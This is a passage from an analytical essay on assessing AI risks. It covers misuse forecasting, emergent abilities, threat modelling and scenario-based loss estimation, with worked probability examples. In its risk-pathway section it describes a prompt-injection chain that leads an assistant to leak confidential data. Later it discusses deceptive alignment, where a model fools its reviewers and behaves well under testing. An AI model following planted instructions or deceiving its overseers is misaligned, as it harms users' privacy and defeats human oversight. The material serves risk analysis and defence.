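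chance of a new kind in February ≈ 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The true chance is almost three times the estimate, and the developer could not have foreseen this from January's data. Li and colleagues' correction for a changed mixture of cases doesn't help, because January's sample contains no browser conversations to reweight. A frontier model continually gains users, tools and techniques, so its developer is always estimating from an outdated sample.

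### People who ignore the stated use

An operational design domain limits what a responsible customer does, but a fraudster has no reason to follow it. An average failure rate can also understate the risk from deliberate misuse. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in a million. With ten million prompts a day, that is ten dangerous answers, mostly to people who didn't want them. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and post it online. Anyone who uses that prompt may get a dangerous answer nearly every time, however low the average across all users.

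In many cases of misuse, nothing goes wrong inside the model. Misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of routes to catastrophe. If someone asks for a fluent Portuguese translation of an email requesting bank details, the hazard is a good translation. An analyst who looks for failing parts or departures from the intended function will find neither.

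Misuse also belongs partly to safety and partly to security, which are separate professions. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from a system, and security as protecting a system from attackers. Someone who tricks a model into helping with a crime attacks the system to harm somebody else. Khlaaf would include security analysis within a wider safety assessment, which makes sense, but Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the products around them.

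### A thin record of incidents

Engineers usually study past incidents to find hazards they hadn't thought of. AI developers can do this with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collect reports of harm involving AI. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention, which aren't necessarily the most frequent or severe.

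For example, suppose that in one year AI produces 20 fake videos of politicians and causes 1,000 wrong decisions about welfare payments. People report half of the videos but only 1% of the wrong decisions, because most claimants never learn why they lost their money. The database will contain ten reports of each, although the wrong decisions are 50 times as common. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, analysts also need to know how many times people used the systems without harm.

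Recorded incidents come from past models and past uses. A newly released model has the shortest record, and it may have abilities that no earlier model had. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have also introduced many safeguards only recently, and that some have no sustained history of use. The hospital could test its assumption that doctors catch 90% of omissions, but a developer with a new misuse filter may have no comparable figure for how often the filter works against real attackers.

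A database entry proves that a harm can happen, but we can conclude very little from the lack of one. Expert-written catalogues of AI risks fill some of the gaps because they can include harms that nobody has reported. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that these catalogues can also seem complete when they are not.

### Whether new abilities come with a warning

Wei and colleagues argued that developers can't predict some of a larger model's abilities from smaller models. This limits how much of the list developers can write before they finish training. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. Typically, scores stay close to chance as models grow and then rise sharply. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and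 Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion, so the threshold in one family was a poor guide to the other.

Experts could also misjudge why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on one test of word meaning, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without the major architectural change they had proposed.

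Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that researchers create these apparent jumps by their choice of metric. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(full credit) = p^10

As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The model has improved gradually at the individual steps, but a graph of its scores looks flat at first and then steep.

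Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six tasks where scores stayed near chance, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text. The loss improved even in the small models. But they couldn't use it to predict when the scores would start to rise, and they had also found jumps on classification tests, where a model only picks a label rather than completing a chain of steps.

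Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the metric argument on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures: the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. Performance still began to improve only when the model's loss in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, fell below a certain level. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps could be real. The metric therefore explains some of the jumps, but probably not all.

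All-or-nothing scoring is also appropriate in some safety work. A ten-step cyberattack that fails at the ninth step may do little damage, so p^10 can be a better measure of the risk than p. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't object to such metrics in themselves. A developer can track the individual steps for early warning and the complete attack to judge how close the danger is. But the developer must already have thought of the attack and divided it into steps.

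### Better forecasts of test scores

Later research suggests that a model's score on a particular task is often hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit the usual formula on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one research group's data but rose and fell in another's, where the questions offered fewer answer choices and other details differed. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say better techniques may overcome the problem.

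Two papers from 2026 suggest that they can. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and detailed measurements of its loss. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of formula. It also worked on tasks and model families absent from its training data.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the harder case, where small models score almost zero and leave no trend to extend. They make the test easier by degrees, for instance by showing a model the first 30% of a worked solution. Small models then start to score, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow. In its simplest form, their formula is:

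accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = aC + bH + c

C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the size of the hint. The researchers fit a, b and c to results from small models, then set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

With made-up values of a = 2, b = 6 and c = −46, a small model with C = 20 would score 0.2% without a hint, 5% with half the solution and 50% with all of it. A model trained with a thousand times more computation, so that C = 23, would score 50% without a hint. The full hint and the extra computation each add 6 to z, which is why results from small models with hints can help predict how a large model would score without them.

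In one case, van Adrichem and colleagues used small models to forecast the score of a model trained with at least a thousand times more computation. The larger model solved 25.9% of a set of school maths problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method, which uses hints, cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. It needs problems with verified worked solutions, and they recommend trying it on safety tests but haven't yet done so. Only one of their five model families was purpose-built for this kind of forecasting, so the method may not be as accurate everywhere.

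### Predictable scores and foreseen uses

The dispute over emergence is mainly about whether researchers can predict when a score will rise. Before a developer can list a harm in a hazard register, somebody must also think of it. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts its next model's translation scores to within a point. After release, a criminal group uses the model to run romance scams in a dozen languages that none of its members speak. If nobody had considered this use, the register has no entry for it, even though the developer predicted the ability.

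People can also foresee a use without being able to forecast how a model will score on a test. For example, they could imagine a terrorist using AI to make a chemical weapon without seeing a trend line. A forecast could help a developer judge when to take that scenario seriously. Forecasting is most valuable in cases like this, where people have already identified the harm and built a test for the ability it requires.

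The word "emergent" causes part of the confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers apply it to any ability that a model wasn't explicitly trained for, whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved smoothly. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every apparent jump, models will still have abilities that developers didn't plan and uses that they didn't consider. Smooth improvement would, however, give developers a better chance of noticing a known danger early.

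### Assessing one application at a time

Khlaaf's view implies that the engineers who started with the bare model chose the wrong task. She holds that assessors should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, as aviation authorities certify each type of aircraft. The causes and consequences of a flaw depend on how the model is used. An invented detail may improve a short story, but in medical advice it may poison a patient. She considers it unproductive to assume that assessors must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. She also doesn't think a catalogue of all possible harms can replace these assessments, because it doesn't show how likely each harm is in a given system.

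Her approach has a practical advantage that the incompleteness argument can obscure. If a regulator required an assessment for each use, a hospital couldn't deploy a model for a use that nobody had assessed, so gaps in a general list of hazards would matter less. Airlines already work under a rule like this.

The rule depends on people applying for a certificate, which scammers won't do. Khlaaf's approach can still partly work against misuse when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can enforce some limits by closing accounts, filtering requests and watching for abuse. But the developer has to know what to filter, so somebody must first study what the model could do for a criminal. That means assessing the model rather than any approved application.

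Even this control disappears when a developer releases open weights, because anyone can then download the trained parameters and run the model. The developer can state an intended use in the licence, but it can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Downloaders can fine-tune the model, leave out the filters that surrounded it, or combine it with other models. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues, for harmless reasons, blended the word-by-word predictions of small open-weight models with those of a stronger model that had seen the solutions, which raised the small models' scores. An assessment of the original application doesn't cover any of these changes.

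A model can also act before any product exists. A developer may let a new model run programs during training and testing, or give it to its own researchers to write code. Khlaaf's method can cover some of this, since "coding assistant for our research staff" is an application with users, permissions and limits that the developer can specify. The method is harder to apply to an experiment meant to discover what the model can do. The developer can still restrict which computers and networks the model can reach, but must choose those restrictions before knowing the model's abilities.

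Separate assessments can also miss the combined effect of many organisations using the same model. The hospital expected 0.25 harms a year from missing allergies, which it rated as remote. If 200 similar hospitals use the same model, the expected total is 50 a year, though each hospital still rates the risk as remote. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures may become correlated when institutions share a model. For example, one faulty update could make the letters worse at all 200 hospitals in the same week.

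Khlaaf shows that a claim of safety means little without a stated use, and that a hospital can assess its use of a model to write letters without waiting for someone to assess everything else the model can do. She doesn't show that such assessments would together cover the model, and they leave out criminals, people who download the model, and the developer's own experiments. Because of these gaps, the developer has reason to look for abilities that could cause severe harm in anyone's hands, whether or not a customer wants them, though it doesn't have to test every conceivable task. For example, it needs to know before release whether the model could help somebody design a nerve agent, which the hospital has no reason to check.

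## How is a harm that has never happened analysed?

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help cause a disaster usually has no past disaster to study. Its analysts can instead reason forward from something the model can do to what that would let people do, or backward from a severe harm to what would have to happen first.

Suppose testers find that a new model is good at spotting flaws in software. Reasoning forward, an analyst sees that criminals could use the flaws to break into hospital networks, and that a hospital without its records may have to turn ambulances away. Reasoning backward, the analyst starts from a week in which no hospital in a region can take emergency patients and asks what could cause it. Many hospitals would have to lose their systems at once, so criminals would need to attack each one or a supplier the hospitals all share. Someone who started from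 the model's abilities might never have thought of the supplier.

Forward reasoning can only start from abilities that somebody has found or expects, and it soon branches into more outcomes than anyone can study. Backward reasoning covers only harms that somebody has imagined. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore combines the two, using chains that start from harms to look for gaps in chains that start from abilities. Analysts often call this work threat modelling, especially when the chain includes a person who intends the harm.

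### Searching by category

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a nuclear plant is to suffer a damaged core, and by what sequence of events. They can combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, so Wisakanto and colleagues start from a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

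- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as cybersecurity or biochemistry
- affordances, such as access to the internet
- impact domains, the parts of the world that could suffer, such as people's health, public infrastructure or ecosystems

Harms can start from capabilities, domain knowledge or affordances, and they end in impact domains, so assessors can work through the taxonomy in either direction.

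The taxonomy has five levels, from these broad categories down to individual hazards. The listed hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. They can borrow from catalogues in other fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of techniques that computer attackers use. An assessor might use its entry on phishing to derive a hazard in which a model uses its knowledge of psychology to write a deceptive message for each victim.

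Assessors examine each aspect in up to three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect to its highest plausible level and hold the others constant. For a model that plans well but can only write text, they consider what would change if it could also run programs. They also look separately for harms that come from competence and from incompetence. A competent model might help a gang break into a hospital's network, while an incompetent model guarding that network might overlook the gang. Competence and incompetence together can be worse than either alone. A gang might tell a model to lock only the billing records, and the model might skilfully lock everything because it can't tell which machines keep patients alive.

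Finally, assessors check pairs of aspects for harms that neither would allow alone. Larger combinations can also create new harms. For example, reasoning ability, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system could together allow attacks that no two of them would. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend looking for these larger combinations in known or imagined threats instead of checking every possible combination.

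### From a hazard to a rating

Analysts next connect each hazard to a harm. A risk pathway is the chain of steps from a model's capability or behaviour to a specific harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide each pathway into six elements. One of their examples involves an assistant that searches a store of documents.

1. Source aspect: the assistant can add outside documents to its store.
2. Hazard near the source: an attacker could supply a document with hidden instructions.
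3. Intermediate step: the assistant processes the document and stores it.
4. Propagation: while answering a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. Hazard near the harm: the assistant sends confidential data to an outsider.
6. Terminal aspect: people lose their privacy.

Assessors then rate the pathway's severity and likelihood. They use broad bands, because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would suggest precision they don't have. The severity bands cover deaths as well as effects on money, jobs, politics and the environment, but the death tolls show how far apart the bands are.

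| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

To estimate likelihood, assessors break the pathway into steps. A simple version has three, where the vertical bar means "given that":

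P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Multiplying made-up probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.04 gives 0.002, or one in 500. This falls in likelihood level 6, which runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A matrix combines the severity and likelihood ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a severe harm at this likelihood scores 5. The final report card shows the highest score in each group of aspects, not the average, so mild pathways don't lower the score of a group that contains a grave one.

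The likelihood scale has a gap between level 1, which stops at one in 100 million, and level 0, which starts beyond one in a trillion. An assessor who puts the odds of a global catastrophe at one in a billion must therefore choose between a score of 6 at level 1 and a score of 0 at level 0.

### A narrower search

Large AI developers search a smaller area in more depth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) summarises the practice of its members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Analysts consult experts to pick promising areas, then study them through forecasts, workshops, historical comparisons and tabletop exercises. They narrow a broad context, such as chemical and biological weapons, to specific outcomes, such as an unskilled person making a known chemical weapon or an expert developing a new biological one. A finished scenario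 specifies the attacker's tasks, the model abilities they would exploit and the other tools they would need. Developers can then test for those abilities.

The two methods would treat an attack on a single hospital differently. It could reach the lowest severity level in Wisakanto and colleagues' method, which starts at one death or $10 million in damage. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, so its members would be more likely to study an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once.

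Wisakanto and colleagues knowingly give up depth for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that breadth leaves a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. The Forum's members avoid that problem by concentrating on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. A harm outside these areas is analysed only if somebody notices it, though some developers look for new risks by studying how people use released models.

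Fault trees and event trees help analysts state the logic of a scenario exactly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to AI. Its event tree starts with the release of a poorly safeguarded model that can design convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The branches end in outcomes ranging from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

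Their fault tree traces a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election back to its causes. It combines convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight OR precise targeting of voters OR amplification by a platform. Without brackets, this could mean that precise targeting is enough by itself to destabilise an election, or that it matters only when combined with convincing fake media. This ambiguity can go unnoticed in a written scenario, but analysts have to resolve it before they can calculate anything.

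### Criminals, a model and a hospital

Criminals already extort hospitals by locking their computer systems and demanding money, so analysts have a record of such attacks without AI. They have much less evidence of how a newly released model would change these attacks. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the barriers that could stop them and the final harm. If a gang used a model to extort a hospital, the hazard would be a model skilled with computer networks, the conditions would include a gang able to use it, and the barriers would be the hospital's security staff and backups.

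The attack has four stages. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded.

| Stage | What has to happen | Probability without the model | Successes in 200 attempts if this stage never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The gang gets into some part of the hospital's network | 0.5 | 8 |
| Reach | It gets to essential systems before anyone stops it | 0.2 | 20 |
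| Disruption | It locks those systems, and the hospital can't quickly restore them | 0.4 | 10 |
| Payment | The hospital pays | 0.5 | 8 |

P(success) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02

At 200 attempts a year, four succeed. If the model raises the probability of reach from 0.2 to 0.4, the product doubles to 4%, and eight succeed.

These figures count the gang's successes, but patients suffer once the gang disrupts a hospital, even if the hospital refuses to pay. Without the model, 4% of attempts (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4), or 8 in 200, disrupt a hospital. With the model, 16 in 200 do. Analysts who count only paid ransoms would miss half of the disrupted hospitals.

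In this example, the risk score under Wisakanto and colleagues' bands can stay the same even though the number of successful attacks doubles. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 98% without the model and over 99.9% with it. Both fall in the highest likelihood level, so the score changes only if the total damage moves up a severity level. Broad bands are useful for comparing extortion with a pandemic, but too coarse for judging whether a safeguard has halved the number of extortions.

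### What to measure and where to set a threshold

Doubling the probability of any stage doubles the product, but the least likely stage matters most because its probability has the most room to rise. A model that made entry certain could only double the number of successful attacks, from four to eight, while one that made reach certain could raise it fivefold, to 20. A developer with a limited budget should therefore first test whether its model helps people with reach, unless it has reason to think the model couldn't help much. The least likely stage is also a good place for a defence, such as better monitoring of the hospital's network.

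The same arithmetic can produce a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards or a halt. Suppose the developer decides that its model must not add more than two successful attacks a year to the existing four. Six successes in 200 attempts is 3%, so:

0.5 × reach × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, which gives reach = 0.3

The developer could build a replica of a hospital network and recruit people with roughly the skills of a gang. It would give half of them the model and half only existing tools. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the model has reached the limit. The developer would be wise to set the threshold lower, perhaps at 25%, because real criminals may have more time and better tools than the recruits. The developer would need almost 300 people in each group to tell 30% from 20% reliably by the usual statistical standards.

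That is one reason developers often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks to estimate how much an AI model would help at each point in an attack. Experts estimated how much help a given score implies. The paper presents nine risk models of cybercrime, including ransomware. In seven, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than with little or no AI. The estimated help was greatest in gaining initial access, running malicious programs and causing the final damage, so a real analysis might find the greatest concern at a different stage from the one that looks weakest in the hospital example. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

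They also criticise thresholds that depend on one capability alone. Suppose the model also raises entry from 0.5 to 0.6. The developer's limit of 3% then corresponds to a reach of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 would be too lenient. If the number of attempts rises from 200 to 300, the total rises to six even if the model's effect on a single attack stays the same. A capability threshold therefore depends on assumptions about the rest of the pathway, and developers need to recalculate it when those assumptions change.

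### Linked stages and extra attempts

The calculation goes wrong if analysts measure the stages separately and ignore how they are connected. Suppose half of the 200 attempts target well-defended hospitals and half target poorly defended ones.

| | Entry | Reach | Disruption | Payment | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Poorly defended | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.2% |
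| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.7% |

The average for each stage is unchanged, and multiplying the averages still gives 2%. But the true rate is 3.7%, or about seven successes instead of four, because a gang that gets into a poorly defended hospital usually finds the later stages easier too. The link can also work the other way, as when a clumsy entry alerts the security staff and makes reach less likely.

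A model can also link the stages' chances of success. If a gang finds a way around the model's safeguards at the entry stage, the same trick may work at every later stage, so an analyst shouldn't treat four refusals as four independent barriers. For such cases, Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how the probability of each event depends on others.

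AI may also change how many attempts criminals make. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the attempts each makes separately from the chance of success and the damage. Suppose 20 gangs make ten attempts each. A model that writes messages and handles routine work might attract ten more gangs and let all 30 make 20 attempts each. At a 2% success rate, the number of successful attempts would rise from four to 12. But newcomers may be less skilled and choose targets carelessly. If only 0.5% of the extra 400 attempts succeed, the overall success rate falls from 2% to 1%. An analyst who tracked only that rate would think the problem had improved, even though successful attempts had risen from four to six.

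Attackers also learn from their failures. In Touzet and colleagues' example, a phishing gang uses what it learned from its first 100 failed attempts to design the 101st, so treating the attempts as identical and independent would underestimate the chance that one eventually works. Defenders can learn too, for instance when one hospital warns others. AI may also let gangs attack larger and better-defended victims, which would increase the damage from each success even if the number of successes stayed the same.

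### Telling an analysis from a story

"AI will cripple the health service" is a story that may turn out to be true, but nobody can tell what evidence would support it or count against it. The extortion scenario is more useful because it has four stages, and somebody who disagrees can say which one they doubt. Adding vivid detail to a story often makes it more convincing, although each extra condition can only make the whole chain less likely. Writing the chain as a product of the steps' probabilities makes this harder to forget.

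Analysts also need to say what they would expect to see if the scenario were beginning. For example, hospitals might report more intrusions, or intruders reaching patient records in hours instead of days. Murray and colleagues argue that it helps to put numbers on these predictions. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the annual figures don't rise, they can review their model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong.

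Third, the analysis must compare the model with existing tools. If a gang could do equally well with ordinary software and a search engine, the new model adds little risk. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that comparing each model with whatever is already available can lead to "risk creep". Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each raises reach by 0.04. Each release adds only 0.8 successful attacks a year, which is below the limit of two, but together they raise the total from four to eight. The third model would exceed the limit if it were compared with a fixed baseline from before the first release. The drawbacks of a fixed baseline are that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

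Finally, analysts should decide in advance what finding would make them drop the scenario. For example, they might drop it if skilled people with full use of the model do no better at any stage than people with existing tools, and the model doesn't make attacks noticeably cheaper or faster. The test has to be serious, and the decision would apply only to that model and its current tools.

Some scenarios can't easily meet this last condition. One of Touzet and colleagues' examples is deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. They rate the chance of detecting the deception as extremely low by definition, which helps give the scenario an extremely high priority. But a deceptive model would also behave well in tests, so good behaviour there is only weak evidence against the scenario.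 Analysts would need other evidence, for instance from the model's internal workings, and would need to say beforehand what result would reassure them. Until they can do that, a high rating mostly reflects how bad the outcome would be.

### Whether a taxonomy gives false assurance

Even when assessors fill in every category of a taxonomy, they can score only the pathways to harm they have thought of. If the highest score on the report card is 5, that is the highest among the scenarios they considered, but a manager may take it to mean that nothing worse could happen. The categories may also narrow the search, because people tend to think of hazards that resemble the examples in front of them.

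Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, describe their method as sampling, and acknowledge that predefined categories may anchor assessors. But they reply that working without a taxonomy is usually worse, because assessors tend to return to the few risks that everyone already discusses, and they leave no record of what they skipped. A taxonomy lets a reviewer see that a team wrote 12 scenarios about cybersecurity and none about ecosystems.

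This is a good reason to use a taxonomy, but not to treat it as complete. Murray and colleagues describe their method as designed to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", but later say, more realistically, that the range of risks is too vast to model every scenario. A report card would be less misleading if it gave the number of scenarios behind each score and listed the areas assessors left out.

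### Feedback and slow social harm

Real causes also often don't run in one direction, as chains of events tend to. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that requiring a direct line from cause to failure excludes remote and indirect causes. In the extortion example, the ransom payments could be such a cause if, say, each one paid for 25 extra attempts the following year.

| Successful attacks | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
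|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model (2%) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| With the model (4%) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 56 |

The four-stage calculation predicts that the model will double the number of successful attacks. Over three years, the feedback almost triples it.

Analysts can add a loop like this once somebody has noticed it. To help assessors notice such loops, Wisakanto and colleagues list "propagation operators", ways a harm can spread or grow between steps. In one of their examples, a model makes biased diagnoses. The small harms accumulate, other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias, and medical practice adapts until it relies on them. But assessors can't calculate the combined effect of these mechanisms from a list alone, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave to future work the network models that can represent feedback loops.

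Slow social harms fit even less well. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe "enfeeblement", in which people increasingly hand important work to machines until they no longer know how to manage without them. They also describe "eroded epistemics", in which misinformation or manipulative AI leaves people less able to reason well. In both cases there may be no attacker, no attempts to count and no day on which a stage succeeds. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

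Analysts can still study such a harm by measuring a change over time. A hospital could switch off its computers for a planned drill each year and record how long staff take to resume work on paper. If they need two hours in the first year and a whole day five years later, the hospital has evidence of growing dependence without describing a chain of events. This would also matter to the extortion scenario, because a hospital that can no longer work on paper is easier to disrupt. If that raises the probability of disruption from 0.4 to 0.6, successful attacks increase by half even if no criminal gets a better model.

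## Can unprecedented harms be given probabilities?

For years, the US government has required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a radioactive car bomb explodes in Atlanta, and insurers must add up property damage from the blast and contamination, lost business income, and medical costs for workers in the area. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Carpenter (2026) describes two more scenarios, a cyberattack that takes down several cloud-computing platforms at once and a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port.

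Carpenter and colleagues point out that the government asks mainly about the size of the loss, not its likelihood. The size helps to show whether an insurer could pay its claims after an attack. Setting a premium, or deciding how much to spend on prevention, also requires an estimate of how often such an attack will happen. Carpenter wants the government to run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. *Dark Speculation*, which he co-wrote, describes a version that would estimate frequencies as well as losses.

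### Separating the story from the price

Their process has two groups, one that writes scenarios and one that prices them.

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
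4. The agency adds the estimates for imagined events to the estimates for observed ones.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new total.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

In one sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, makes the agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. The cars carry 5,000 people before the city shuts the subway down. The scenario includes details as specific as the time of day and the fact that nobody notices the terrorist's gloves because it is winter.

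Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to include a point where a different action would have prevented the loss. Here, a monitoring system could have flagged the questions the terrorist asked the model, and security agencies could then have checked the laboratories. If the underwriters also priced a version with the monitoring in place, the difference between the two prices would show roughly what the monitoring is worth.

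The agency should keep writing scenarios as long as it expects the next one to be worth more than the cost of writing and assessing it. It may never reach a stopping point if AI keeps creating new kinds of threat.

### What an analyst misses

Carpenter and colleagues borrow their model of losses from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and a quiet decade makes the next one neither more nor less likely. Each catastrophe causes a loss, and the average loss is ξ (xi). The expected loss per year is the product of the two:

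expected annual loss = λ × ξ

The estimate deliberately leaves out losses that build up gradually, such as a hospital's growing inability to work on paper.

They then compare two analysts. One uses the estimates from the scenario exercise. The other doesn't take part, but still picks up a share π of the imagined risk, perhaps from news reports or conversations with colleagues. The second analyst's error, relative to the first analyst's estimate, is:

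error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters price an attack at $5 billion and expect it once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02. If the second analyst picks up 30% of the risk, the error is:

(0.3 − 1) × 0.02 × $5 billion = −$70 million a year

The minus sign means the analyst's figure is too low. The analyst makes a similar error for each imagined risk, and the errors add up.

The second analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. An expected loss of $100 million a year is an average of many years with no loss and a few with a loss of $5 billion. If every attack costs exactly $5 billion, the standard deviation of the annual loss is about $710 million, but the second analyst would put it at about $390 million. An insurer that relied on the lower figure might hold too little in reserve.

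All of these figures depend on λ, which is the number that nobody can look up.

| Attacks per year (λ) | Expected annual loss | Amount the second analyst misses | Chance of ten years without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $10 million | $7 million | 98% |
| 0.02 | $100 million | $70 million | 82% |
| 0.2 | $1 billion | $700 million | 14% |

A tenfold change in λ, the assumed annual rate, changes the answer tenfold. Waiting for evidence doesn't help much, because ten years without an event would count against the highest rate but hardly distinguish the other two. Even 150 such years wouldn't rule out a rate of 0.02 per year, which would give a 5% chance of a run that long.

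The value of the exercise also depends on what people would have worked out without it. If public discussion raised π from 0.3 to 0.8, the second analyst would miss only $20 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the exercise to be most useful in its early rounds, before everyone else has learned the same things.

### Missing compared with what?

The $70 million is a shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.002, so the true expected loss is $10 million a year. The analyst who ignored the exercise and estimated $30 million is then much closer than the underwriters, who estimated $100 million. Under the formula, the analyst is still $70 million short, because Carpenter and colleagues assume that somebody outside the process can't produce a better estimate than somebody inside it. That may often be true, but the formula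 depends on this assumption, so it can't be evidence for it.

In the model, the underwriters' loss estimates contain mistakes that average out to zero, so they make the total less certain without pushing it up or down. Real mistakes may not average out. People who have never seen an event can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the true loss is $5 billion, half the underwriters say $500 million and the other half say $50 billion. Their average is about $25 billion, five times too high, even though equal numbers erred by the same factor in each direction. (The geometric mean, which averages the factors, would give $5 billion.) A larger group won't correct the error either if all its members took their figures from the same consultant.

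The details that let an underwriter price the Atlanta bomb also make the event less likely. Suppose a radioactive bomb explodes in some American city once in 500 years, one in 20 of those bombs explodes in Atlanta, and the wind there blows towards the north-east a quarter of the time. A bomb in Atlanta with a wind towards the north-east would then be expected about once in 40,000 years.

1/500 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1/40,000

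The underwriter has estimated the loss from an event that occurs once in 40,000 years, and specifying the street corner or time of day would make it rarer still. Multiplying that loss by 1/40,000 gives the expected annual loss from that one version of the attack. Multiplying it by 1/500 assumes the Atlanta attack is typical of all such attacks, which will overstate the total if the scenario uses an unusually expensive city or an unusually bad wind. Either calculation can be useful, but the scenario has to make clear which event the frequency refers to.

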